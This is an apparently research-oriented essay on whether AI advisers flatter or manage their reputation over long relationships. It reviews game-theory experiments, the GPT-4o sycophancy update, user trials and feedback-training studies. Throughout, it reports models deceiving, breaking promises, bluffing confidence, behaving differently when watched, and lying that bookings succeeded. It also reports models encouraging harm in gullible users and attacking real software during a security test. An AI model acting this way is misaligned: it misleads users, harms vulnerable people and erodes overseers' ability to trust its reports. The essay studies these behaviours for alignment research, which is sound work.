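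Suppose a founder asks an AI adviser which of two markets is larger, when each is equally likely to be. The founder can check the answer only against a private hunch, which is right 70% of the time, while the adviser's research is right 80% of the time. If the adviser doesn't know the hunch, an honest answer based on research will match it 62% of the time, compared with 50% for a guess, so rewarding matches encourages research. But once the adviser knows the hunch, it can match it every time by repeating it, and the reward no longer encourages research.

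The founder could pay a flat fee instead. The adviser would then have no reason to agree, but also no financial reason to do the research. Prendergast finds that firms may do best to give up incentive pay in order to keep workers honest, and that the problem is likely to make decisions more centralised. Prendergast and Topel (1993) argue in *Favoritism in Organizations* that direct checks on supervisors' decisions can also create yes men, so firms tend to use less performance-related pay and rely on bureaucratic rules.

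This theory assumes much less foresight than the mechanic's story does. A worker who thinks only about the next evaluation will conform. A model may do the same if developers train it on ratings from people who can judge a reply only against their own beliefs. Patience matters if the worker expects someone to compare the advice with the results later. If every later evaluation also depends on the supervisor's opinion, a patient worker has as much reason to agree as an impatient one.

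### People who lie in order to look honest

In the models, a concern for reputation could make lying worthwhile, but this doesn't show that people lie for that reason. In *Lying to appear honest* (2020), Choshen-Hillel, Shaw and Caruso tested their suspicion that people would hide the truth when it was so favourable that it sounded made up. In four studies, they gave realistic scenarios to lawyers, university students and online participants, who said they would under-report an extremely favourable outcome to avoid seeming dishonest.

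In three further studies, participants played a game of chance in private and reported how many times they had won, with real money at stake. Some of those who had won very often reported fewer wins, giving up money to avoid looking like liars. The last two studies found that the worry was justified, because other people do suspect that someone who reports so many wins has exaggerated.

Greed can't explain these lies, because they cost the participants money. Choshen-Hillel told the online magazine Inverse that some people may under-report out of modesty or to avoid a backlash from their peers. She also expected people to tell the truth more often when they know others will believe them, for instance because they have a reputation for honesty. If so, the pressure to tell this kind of lie should be strongest early in a relationship.

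*Dishonesty as a signal of trustworthiness* reports a die-rolling study with 3,137 participants in which a six paid the most. People in the top 10% on Honesty-Humility, a personality trait, reported an estimated 28% fewer sixes than full honesty would have produced, compared with 5% fewer for the bottom 10%. The high scorers also reported too many threes and fours, which divided the money more equally. The 28% estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range from 4% to 48%, and either a wish to seem trustworthy or a preference for fairness could explain the pattern equally well.

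People can also keep up an honest appearance while cheating. In an experiment called *Honest Lies*, participants predicted die rolls and later reported the results themselves. The experimenters paid them for accurate predictions, so they could earn the most by making a convenient prediction and then reporting rolls to match. *Honest Lies* found clear evidence of misreporting, yet 95% of participants gave up some of the possible profit to look honest. Abeler and colleagues combined data from 90 experiments and concluded that people tell the truth mainly because they prefer to be honest and to be seen as honest. The desire to be seen as honest can give people a reason to lie when the truth looks suspicious.

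None of this required long-term planning. A participant who gives up a prize to impress an experimenter gains little from that good opinion later, so the behaviour looks more like Byrnes's immediate reward for imagined approval than like planning for a later benefit. It shows that people will give up a prize to look honest, but not how they would weigh a year of disapproval against a better reputation in year three.

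### The founder's adviser over three years

Now suppose the founder's adviser wants the company to succeed and cares about its own reputation only so that the founder keeps listening. In month 1 it can safely warn about the cancellations, because they appear in the founder's own figures. Morris's problem arises with matters of judgement, such as whether the product's design is dull. A founder who suspects the adviser of praising everything will trust it more if it criticises the design, even a good one. The adviser will also gain trust by praising a dull design if the founder suspects critics of working for a competitor.

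If an AI adviser cared about its reputation and users already suspected it of flattery, it might invent faults in good work to show its independence. Like flattery, this criticism would be a false statement made to improve the user's opinion of the adviser, even though it would look like the opposite of sycophancy.

The pressure to be a yes man would probably grow during the first year. By month 10, the adviser has heard the founder's views on pricing, hiring and competitors, so it can predict which advice will sound sensible in the monthly review. Once there is a full year of accounts, the founder can compare old forecasts with what happened, and agreement alone becomes less valuable. The adviser can always flatter the founder on questions the accounts never settle, such as whether a rejected market would have been better.

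The mechanic's problem is less serious for this adviser because the founder returns every month and benefits from finding out whether the adviser is good. It would be more serious for an AI system that advises thousands of founders once each. If the public knew only how often the system told people to close their companies, a run of justified recommendations to close could drive new users away, giving a patient system a reason to encourage a founder who ought to stop.

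The adviser might also understate a success. If a change it recommended cut cancellations from 50% to 5% in month 20, the adviser might report 15% because the true figure sounds invented. The founder could quickly catch that lie by checking the records, so the adviser would be more tempted to understate results that only it can see.

In month 36 the well-meaning adviser has no later advice to give, so it has no reputational reason to lie and tells the founder what it believes. The approval-seeker in the threshold model instead flatters for the last five months of its contract, because it has little future approval left to lose.

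## Behaviours that would tell the two kinds apart

A reputation manager and an adviser that takes pride in honesty can give the same advice in month 1, so researchers have to change the situation and see whether the adviser's honesty changes with it. The table gives predictions for six changes, made one at a time. It assumes that the founder enjoys praise, that the reputation manager wants approval for its own sake, and that the third agent's self-image includes telling people what they don't want to hear.

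| What changes | Turn-level flatterer | Long-horizon reputation manager | Agent with self-image motivation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The relationship is about to end | Flatters as before | Starts to flatter | Stays honest |
| Someone will check the claim later | Flatters as before | Becomes accurate about that claim | Stays honest |
| An influential third party is watching | Flatters as before, unless the observer reacts during the conversation | Says what will impress the observer | Stays honest |
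| The stakes jump | Flatters more if the founder's delight grows | Lies if the gain now exceeds the later approval at risk | Stays honest unless another motive outweighs pride |
| The audience will forget the conversation | Flatters as before | Starts to flatter | Stays honest |
| An unpleasant truth now would earn trust later | Withholds it | Tells it | Tells it, and would do so without the reward |

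Only the reputation manager's honesty depends much on what happens after the conversation. The best evidence that a model is managing its reputation would therefore be that it becomes more or less honest when the only difference is what will happen afterwards.

### Known and unknown endings

The reputation manager in the threshold model can save its flattery for the last few months only if it knows when the contract ends.

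Most experiments on this use the prisoner's dilemma rather than advice-giving. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. They earn 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, but a player who defects against a cooperator earns 5 and the cooperator earns nothing. Defecting always earns more points within a round, so a player who only wants points has a reason to cooperate only if doing so leads the other player to cooperate later.

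Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on games, including ten-round versions with a known last round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in round 1 and stayed above 54% through round 9, then dropped to 0% in round 10. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated almost always in round 1 and 57% of the time in round 10. GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 3% of the time in every round.

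Gemini 3 Pro behaved as the table predicts a reputation manager would. The Gemini 3 models' written reasoning also mentioned trust and reputation often until round 9, then turned to defecting. But the reward was points, so this looks more like Sobel's enemy, who builds trust to exploit it, than like an agent that enjoys being liked. Claude may have cooperated in the last round because it values cooperation in itself, though Affonso notes that the model may not be inclined to reason backwards from the end.

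When players don't know which round is the last, the drop should disappear. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) is consistent with this. Its games lasted 15 rounds, but the prompts never gave the length, and average cooperation stayed between 89% and 95% to the end. The comparison is loose because the two studies also differ in other ways.

Changing only the chance of another round is a stricter test, and the results are inconsistent. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) raised the chance that the game would end after each round from 10% to 25%, and in one tournament to 75%. Google's Gemini became less forgiving and always defected at 75%, as a reputation manager would. OpenAI's model became more forgiving and always cooperated at 75%. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) describes earlier work in which models cooperated often, almost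 regardless of the chance of another round. In *CoopEval* (2026), reputation mechanisms worked better when further rounds were less likely, although theory predicts the opposite.

Some models behave differently when more rounds will follow, even before they have any experience of their partner. In a trust game, one player sends money, which is multiplied before it reaches the other player, who decides how much to return. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025) compared one-shot trust games with the first round of repeated ones. ChatGPT-4 and Claude exchanged more in that first round than in the one-shot games, but Google's older model Bard did not.

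### Claims that someone will check

Suppose the founder asks the adviser to predict next month's cancellations, which the accounts will show, and also asks how investors would have reacted to a plan the company has already dropped, which nobody can check. A reputation manager is likely to be careful about the first answer and generous about the second, while a flatterer is likely to be generous about both.

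The closest experiment, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), deals with promises. It put five copies of a model in a group for ten rounds. In each round, every copy privately planned a move, announced one to the others and then acted. All the copies then saw which had done what they announced, and rated each other's trustworthiness from 1 to 5.

In a game about splitting a restaurant bill, Claude Opus 4.6 broke all its promises in the first round, 6% in the second, and between 12% and 28% in later rounds. GPT-5.2 broke at least 90% of its promises in every round of that game, but in a game about contributing to a shared pool, it went from breaking nearly all of them to 1% by the ninth round. Having their broken promises exposed may have taught the models to keep their word in some games, but the study checked every promise in the same way, so it cannot show whether checking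 caused the change.

In the games with the most broken promises, the models had already described the deviation in their private plans more than 90% of the time. This is evidence of planning, but only within a single round, which a flatterer could also do. Some broken promises left the whole group better off, as when copies of Llama 4 Maverick announced that they would order expensive meals and then ordered cheap ones.

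### Observers

The flatterer tries to please only the founder, so its advice should not change if an observer will only read the transcript later. The reputation manager should adapt to the observer's tastes. Its advice should become blunter if the observer is an investor who dislikes hype, and more flattering if the investor loves optimism. An experiment therefore has to vary the observer's tastes as well as whether there is an observer.

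In *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026) ran 100 debates about AI consciousness, each between four copies of GPT-5.2, and varied who was watching. The variety of vocabulary increased from the first round to the last by 24 to 25% when the instructions said that people were monitoring and evaluating the debate, by 22% when the evaluator was an AI system, and by 18% when researchers were only an audience. This suggests that the model's style depends on who is watching, but variety of vocabulary is not a measure of honesty.

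In the study's unobserved condition, the instructions told the model emphatically that nobody was watching. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) points out that a person who hears this may start to doubt it, which is different from never having thought about observers. A cleaner comparison would use instructions that don't mention observers.

Shapira and colleagues' quiz, described earlier, came closer to testing flattery, and hiding the answers from the user made little difference. But it doesn't show what a model would do in front of an observer who could affect its standing for years.

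### Higher stakes

Multiplying all the stakes by the same factor should not change the reputation manager's behaviour, because it compares the gain now with the approval at risk later, and both grow in proportion. An agent with self-image motivation may also have a breaking point, but that point should not depend on how much of the relationship is left.

In *LH-Deception*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) simulated a long job much like that of the founder's adviser. A model worked through 14 linked consulting tasks for a start-up, with up to three attempts at each. A second model supervised it, giving feedback and keeping a trust score between −1 and 1. Unexpected events put the first model under varying pressure. A third model later read the whole history and flagged any deception.

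Across 20 runs for each of 11 models, the auditor found deception in 21% of interactions for Claude Sonnet 4, the lowest rate, and 79% for DeepSeek V3-0324, the highest. In a further experiment with two models, deception increased as pressure rose from low to high. At the critical level, above high, GPT-4o became less deceptive and often responded to the event with a statement about being honest and reliable.

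However, greater pressure could also make honest work much harder, as well as raising the stakes. In one example, the low-pressure event was losing part of a survey and the critical one was losing all the primary research. Xu and colleagues also did not vary how long the relationship would last, so the results cannot show whether a breaking point depends on it.

Models that deceived more earned less trust from the supervisor, and DeepSeek V3-0324's average fell below −0.75. A competent reputation manager should avoid losing trust this way. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro ignored repeated warnings about its citations, then claimed to have absorbed the instruction while still getting them wrong. A false assurance that the supervisor can easily check fits short-term flattery better than reputation management, although a model that is bad at citations might behave the same way.

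### When the audience forgets

If the founder will forget the conversation and no record will survive, the reputation manager can flatter without risk. Erasing only the adviser's memory doesn't remove that risk, because the founder can still hold the adviser responsible. The earlier studies of stored profiles suggest that this erasure could also make a flatterer worse at flattering, because it removes what the adviser has learned about the founder's tastes.

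*Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested seven families of models at three stages of training. Copies of a model played each other for 200 rounds and could see either the last 2 rounds or the last 40. Across six games, seeing 40 rounds instead of 2 reduced cooperation by about 1 percentage point in base models, 8 points after supervised fine-tuning and 11 points after further optimisation on preferences or rewards.

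This result may not count against reputation management, even though a player has more reason to behave well when misdeeds stay visible for longer. The limit also changes what each player can react to, since forty rounds contain more old defections to punish than two. The prediction in the table is only about what a player expects others to remember.

Changing partners is closer to erasing the audience's memory, because a new partner has no history with the player. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% when partners kept changing. Several models kept cooperating by default in both conditions. That looks more like a fixed habit than reputation management, but the comparison used only one set of payoffs and one set of human data. None of these studies measured whether a model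 flatters more when its audience will forget.

### Admitting weakness to earn trust

The last condition in the table involves a sacrifice now. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) provides the closest test of it. An AI agent knows how likely it is to succeed at a task and reports either high or low confidence. The user then decides whether to pay the agent for the work. Reporting low confidence usually loses the agent that round's fee but can protect or improve its reputation, while reporting high confidence and then failing can damage it.

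In their two-round version, the second round represents the rest of the relationship. Let *w* be the weight on the current fee and 1 − *w* the weight on the later fee. Suppose a hard task fails about 85% of the time and a failure would end the user's trust. A bluff gains *w* now and loses an average of 0.85 × (1 − *w*) later, so it is worthwhile when *w* is above about 0.46.

The researchers gave a language model its true chance of success and tested it with 100 combinations of weights and user beliefs. The model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. Below the threshold, the weights made little difference. Above it, the model bluffed about 12 percentage points more often where a failure could end the user's trust, and about 16 points more often where trust would survive a failure.

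The model fell between a flatterer, which would bluff every time, and an agent proud of its honesty, which never would, and it showed some sensitivity to the future. When the user was certain to accept a high report, the model estimated the chance of acceptance at only 68% on average. It also underestimated how secure its reputation was, and it bluffed less than the theory predicts for a fully strategic agent.

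The pattern persisted on real mathematics questions, where the model had to estimate its own accuracy. Its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 9.6 percentage points when the researchers asked directly, and by 19.2 points in the game. But the experiment did not independently vary the chance of a later check, and the user was a mathematical rule for updating beliefs perfectly. The experiment is still the best evidence so far that a model can trade present approval against future trust, at least when a game specifies the value of each.

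### Imitation, instructions and suspicion

A model could produce any of these patterns by imitation, because its training data include accounts of people playing such games and textbooks explaining them. But simply copying human players wouldn't explain all the results. Several models, unlike people, don't become much less cooperative when their partners keep changing. People also cooperate 10 to 20% of the time in the last round of a prisoner's dilemma, according to Affonso, whereas Gemini 3 Pro never did. Its behaviour is closer to the textbook solution, which it could have learned without caring about its reputation in other settings.

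A second problem is that the prompts made reputation valuable. Liu and colleagues described a long-run payoff, Shi and colleagues fed trust ratings into each new round, and Arghal and colleagues specified the value of later fees. A model that follows instructions well will try to manage its reputation when prompted this way. These experiments are therefore better evidence of what models can do when given such a goal than of whether they already have one.

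Models may also suspect that they are being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before their release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. In 96% of runs in one such test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

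A model can suspect it is being tested without acting on that suspicion. In Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, a judge model connected awareness of a test to a specific choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post by cheema (2026), reports these figures and objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

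Honest behaviour in an obvious test is weak evidence of motive. If any of the three agents suspects a test, it has another observer to consider, who may decide whether the model stays in use. A reputation manager then has a reason to be honest even when the founder will forget everything, so it will look like an agent with self-image motivation. A flatterer may try to please the imagined examiner.

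Bad behaviour is more informative. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people's software during a security test. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. In repeat experiments, it frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated.

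Reading a model's reasoning may not tell the two kinds apart either. 凤凰网科技 reported that AISI found GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems without writing out any working, including some that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For earlier models, the equivalent was about 6 minutes. A plan to protect a reputation could be much simpler than these problems and never appear in the written reasoning.

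### An experiment with two forecasts

One experiment could distinguish the three agents without any mention of trust, honesty or reputation. Researchers would write 400 cases in which a founder asks an adviser for two forecasts, such as the share of subscribers who will stay for a year and the share who will upgrade to a more expensive plan. For each forecast, the data support one figure, and the founder openly hopes for a figure 20 percentage points higher.

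The model first makes both forecasts in a separate conversation that contains the data but no founder. This gives a baseline for its actual estimates. It then receives a file of seven earlier monthly sessions, which is the same in every condition, and answers the founder in the eighth session.

In that session, the founder mentions that the accountants will report one of the two figures in three months, and that the company is closing the system that records the other. The researchers swap the two figures in half the cases. They also put the facts about the accounts in the baseline conversation, so that extra care over a figure that will become known isn't mistaken for reputation management.

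Every case has two versions. In one, the founder ends by confirming next month's meeting and promising to compare the accountants' figure with the forecast. In the other, the founder says this is the last session because a new owner takes over tomorrow. The accountants' report will go to the new owner, not the founder, and the founder is deleting the adviser's file.

The measure is how far each forecast moves from the baseline towards the founder's hope. The flatterer should raise all four forecasts, and the agent with self-image motivation should raise none. The reputation manager should raise three but be accurate about the figure that a continuing client will check.

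If the difference between paired forecasts has a standard deviation of 20 points, 400 cases give a standard error of 1 point, which is enough to detect a true difference of 3 points about 80% of the time. Another 100 cases, in which the founder's hope matches the data, would show whether the adviser invents bad news to seem independent.

Before testing a model's ordinary behaviour, the researchers should instruct three copies to act as the three agents. If the forecasts don't separate these copies, the design needs more work. The researchers should also describe the ending in several ways. *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT* (2025) offers a template, with prompts that give an exact number of rounds, a vague number or a 10% chance of termination.

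Both forecasts appear in the same message, so a general suspicion of being tested should not make one more accurate than the other. That suspicion could still make the model honest about both, so the experiment can identify a reputation manager more convincingly than an agent with self-image motivation. To check for imitation, the researchers can ask the model what a typical human consultant would forecast in each case and see whether its own answers match those predictions.

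If a model does behave like a reputation manager, researchers could measure how far ahead it plans by moving the accountants' report from next week to two years away. The forecast for the checked figure should move towards what the founder hopes for once the report is further ahead than the model plans.

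## What happens when approval is measured over weeks or months

Ratings of single replies don't reflect what later happens to the founder's company, so an obvious remedy is to wait before measuring. A developer could measure later satisfaction by asking the founder in month 6 how useful the month-1 advice was. It could also measure later return, meaning how often the founder comes back, or later welfare, such as whether the company has stopped losing money on its customers. These three measures can favour different advisers.

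### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o did well on both an immediate measure and a measure of whether users came back. The company trains ChatGPT's models on several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. In this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and made changes involving memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

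No test before the release tracked sycophancy specifically. The standard evaluations of skills and behaviour generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares the results with the old one, users seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company trusted the users' reaction and later called that the wrong decision. Two days after the release, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions. Restoring an older version then took about 24 hours.

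In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said the problem arose because it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. This diagnosis implies that measuring approval over a longer period would have caught the problem.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, November 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. By April 2025, the share of people who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure inside the company. Four employees said that one version of ChatGPT, which staff called HH, stood out in A/B tests because users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's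 tone objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user, but OpenAI gave more weight to the metrics and released it.

OpenAI used the thumbs ratings to train the model and the return rate to help choose among a handful of finished versions. Choosing among a few versions shapes a model's behaviour much less than training does, but it still selected the flattering one. The daily return rate during a test also cannot show what the same people would do after six months.

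Complaints began as soon as everyone had the new model. One user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", and the model replied that the idea had potential. Unlike someone who proposes a bad idea on purpose, a sincere founder who hears the same thing about a business plan can't immediately recognise it as flattery.

HH was not the only version with this problem. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said at the time that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic, and one of those was the version OpenAI had just restored. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025), a repost of a Wall Street Journal report by Sam Schechner and colleagues, describes the earlier history. OpenAI had trained GPT-4o partly on users' choices between pairs of replies, which ChatGPT collected millions of times a day. Versions trained heavily this way improved little on internal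 tests of science or reasoning, but one person who worked on the model described the increase in daily users as a "wow" bump. In December 2025 Altman asked staff for "better use of user signals". A spokeswoman said OpenAI balances user feedback with expert review and safety systems.

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. It also acknowledges that spending less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. For example, if an adviser fixes the founder's cancellations in one meeting, the founder may not need another.

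### Why flattered people come back

The best evidence on how flattery affects people's desire to return comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, March 2026). Cheng, Lee and colleagues first compared how often 11 leading models and people endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. They report that the models did so 49% more often.

This average covers three sets of requests. On 3,027 general requests for advice, the models' endorsement rate was 48% above the human rate of 39%. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models endorsed the writer's actions 51% of the time. They also endorsed 47% of 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature or lying about when one sent documents. Since 48, 51 and 47 average to 49, the headline figure appears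 to be a difference in percentage points. In that case the models endorsed about 87% of the general requests, not the 58% implied by a literal reading of "49% more often".

Three experiments with 2,405 people then tested the effects. In two, participants imagined a dilemma in which other people had judged them to be at fault, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model for eight turns. Afterwards, those who had talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves 25% more in the right than the others did, and were 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger in the imagined dilemmas. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement.

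Participants still preferred the model that had misled them. They rated its replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted it 6 to 9% more, and said they were 13% more likely to return to it with similar questions. Many described it as objective or fair. Telling participants that a reply came from an AI rather than a person lowered their opinion of the reply but did not weaken its effect on their judgement.

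Cheng and colleagues asked people after one exchange what they would do, but did not track whether they returned. They also compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral condition, because participants often took neutral replies as endorsement. The 13% may therefore reflect a dislike of criticism as much as a liking for flattery. Either one would put the candid model at a disadvantage with a company that counts return visits.

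Counting visits over a longer period only partly corrects this. Suppose that a founder who hears praise has a 95% chance of coming back each month, compared with 90% for a founder who hears the warning about cancellations. Suppose also that the praised founder's company runs out of money after 14 monthly meetings, while the warned founder's company survives. After one year, the flatterer has had an average of 9.2 visits per founder and the honest adviser 7.2. After three years, the flatterer is still ahead by 10.2 to 9.8, because many of the honest adviser's clients have left in annoyance. The honest adviser has more visits after three years only if the flattered company fails after 13 meetings or fewer.

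### Trials that followed users for weeks

If people grew tired of flattery, waiting a few weeks before asking for their opinion might be enough to keep their approval from rewarding it. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of this. The researchers assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations about personal problems over three weeks. The researchers designed the problems so that the user had done, or was considering, something unwise. The neutral version improves on the *Science* study because it allows flattery to be compared with its absence.

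Over the three weeks, people with the sycophantic version continued to find the conversations more helpful than the neutral group did, and had stronger intentions to act on the advice. They also felt more understood by the AI at the start, and this feeling grew faster than in the neutral group. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the AI as to close friends and family.

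They also became slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people, rating them 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. They did not spend less time with others, and the three versions had similar effects on emotional well-being. The drop was linked to how close the AI came to making people feel as understood as their friends did. A survey only about the AI would have missed this drop, because they were pleased with the AI.

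In a separate study, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three versions without labels and choose one to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic version. They tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice.

The participants in the three-week trial received a bonus for finishing all 12 sessions, so their attendance does not show whether they would have come back unpaid. The AI also kept no memory of earlier conversations, so it could neither learn a person's tastes nor be held accountable for the previous week's advice. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) was better suited to measuring whether people come back. It assigned people to the companion chatbot Replika or to word games for three weeks, and checked four weeks after the study ended how much they had chosen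 to continue.

Another large trial found that some of an AI's appeal does fade. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) studied warmth and friendliness rather than flattery. The researchers adjusted the internal activity of a Llama model to make it more or less "relationship-seeking", which included joking, simulating emotion and showing an interest in the user. About 2,000 British adults talked to one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

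In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the lead had shrunk to 4 points. Helpfulness ratings did not differ. Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences, like those developers use in training, overestimate how much people will like this behaviour in the long run. A developer who waited a month before asking for ratings would therefore reward it less.

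Attachment, by contrast, increased. People were sadder when conversations with the relationship-seeking versions ended, increasingly so over the month, and became more likely to say they would seek AI companionship in future. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a split between "liking", the pleasure of an experience, and "wanting", the urge to repeat it, which psychologists also observe in addiction. Satisfaction surveys mostly measure liking, while return rates mostly measure wanting. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to participants' psychological or social health. In this trial, waiting a month would have made a survey a better guide to whether the AI was helping people, but might have made the return rate a worse one.

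If success is measured by visits, the heaviest users also count as the greatest successes. In 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a month-long trial with 981 people. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) reports that the type of chatbot people were assigned made no significant difference, but those who chose to use it more tended to be lonelier and more emotionally dependent. This may be because lonely people use chatbots more, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some people at OpenAI thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough.

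*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) gives better evidence of cause and effect because it randomly assigned people to stop using AI. They were still less lonely two weeks after the break ended. Differences in their sense of competence and autonomy became significant only at this follow-up, so even a trial that measures welfare can miss an effect if it ends too soon. Because the study compared AI use with a break, it cannot show how much of the effect came from flattery.

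### Judging advice after its consequences

None of these trials trained a model on the later measurements. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) came close to doing so in *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation). A rating at the end of a conversation depends on what the rater expects to happen, and the model can influence that expectation. *RLHS* therefore simulates what the user does next and what results, and shows this to the rater before asking for a rating.

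The main test is set in an online shop, where the chatbot can see the features of three products and the customer cannot. Suppose a customer insists on a television with 8K resolution and none of the three has it. A suitable purchase is worth 1, an unsuitable one −1 and no purchase 0. If the chatbot lies and the customer becomes 90% sure that one of the televisions is suitable, the customer expects to gain 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and rates the conversation accordingly. The truth leads to no purchase and an expected gain of 0, so immediate feedback rewards the lie. If the customer instead gives feedback after learning that the television lacks 8K, the lie scores −1 and the truth scores higher, at 0.

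The simulation does not have to be perfect. If it wrongly gave the television 8K resolution 30% of the time, the lie would still score −0.4 on average. A more persuasive lie would not improve that score, because what the chatbot said does not affect the simulated television.

Liang and colleagues trained small Llama models with either immediate or hindsight feedback, using a larger language model to play the customers and raters. With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while the real value of the customers' decisions fell below zero. With hindsight feedback, both rose. The researchers then recruited 200 people, who each shopped with one of the two resulting chatbots and rated it from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

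| Result with human shoppers | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (maximum 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Buyers' regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row shows why OpenAI's kind of A/B test can fail. Before people knew the outcome, they were equally happy with both chatbots.

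Training on hindsight also helped a little outside shopping. On a separate test of sycophancy, where lower is better, the model trained on hindsight scored 0.667, slightly better than the original model (0.685) and the one trained on immediate feedback (0.700).

A shopper finds out straight away whether a television has 8K resolution, but the founder's case is harder. A simulator could use the founder's own figures to calculate how the company's cash would change if half the customers left within three months, and a rater who saw the result would prefer the warning. But if the founder asks whether the product's design is dull, the simulation depends on a guess about how customers would react, and the adviser, like the reputation manager, could still flatter wherever that guess is vague or too optimistic.

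Judging advice in hindsight can replace a bias towards praise with a bias towards caution. In the study with human shoppers, people who bought nothing received no further information, so a chatbot that talked someone out of a suitable purchase would have escaped blame. An adviser that wrongly persuades the founder to abandon a good plan also escapes blame, because nobody sees what the plan would have achieved.

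Simulation also lets the developer avoid rewarding a model for what it actually causes over several months. Such rewards might teach the model to steer people. MONA, a training method that rewards each step according to an overseer's forecast of its value, avoids rewarding real outcomes for a similar reason.

### When users' feedback rewards manipulation

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed that training on users' reactions can make a model harmful and deceptive. A small, safety-trained Llama model was repeatedly trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Within a few rounds, it encouraged drug use and violence in users who wanted support for them. When a flight-booking tool failed, it told users that the booking had succeeded.

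One of their settings involves delayed feedback. Simulated users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, then made their choice and came back later in the same conversation. Those who had gone ahead reported a good experience and gave higher ratings, so the model learned to leave out the risks to get more users to go ahead. The researchers call this setting unrealistic, but it illustrates a general danger. Feedback collected after the pleasure but before the harm can reward a model for changing what people do, whereas an immediate rating rewards it only for what they think of the reply.

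The best-known result comes from an experiment in which Williams and colleagues made only 2% of the simulated users in the therapy setting willing to reward harmful encouragement, and gave those users backgrounds that suggested they were gullible or dependent. The model learned to recognise these users and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. This behaviour would barely change an average over all users, and standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity did not detect it.

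The obvious fixes worked poorly. Adding safety data to the training mix did little, even when it made up 75% of the data. When another model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead talked users out of booking anything, for instance by casting doubt on the weather at their destination.

Williams and colleagues also tried optimising over up to 10 steps. They expected longer horizons to make manipulation worse, but training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly. They attribute this to a weak training method. Their experiments therefore don't show what a model would learn from approval measured over months if the training method were more effective.

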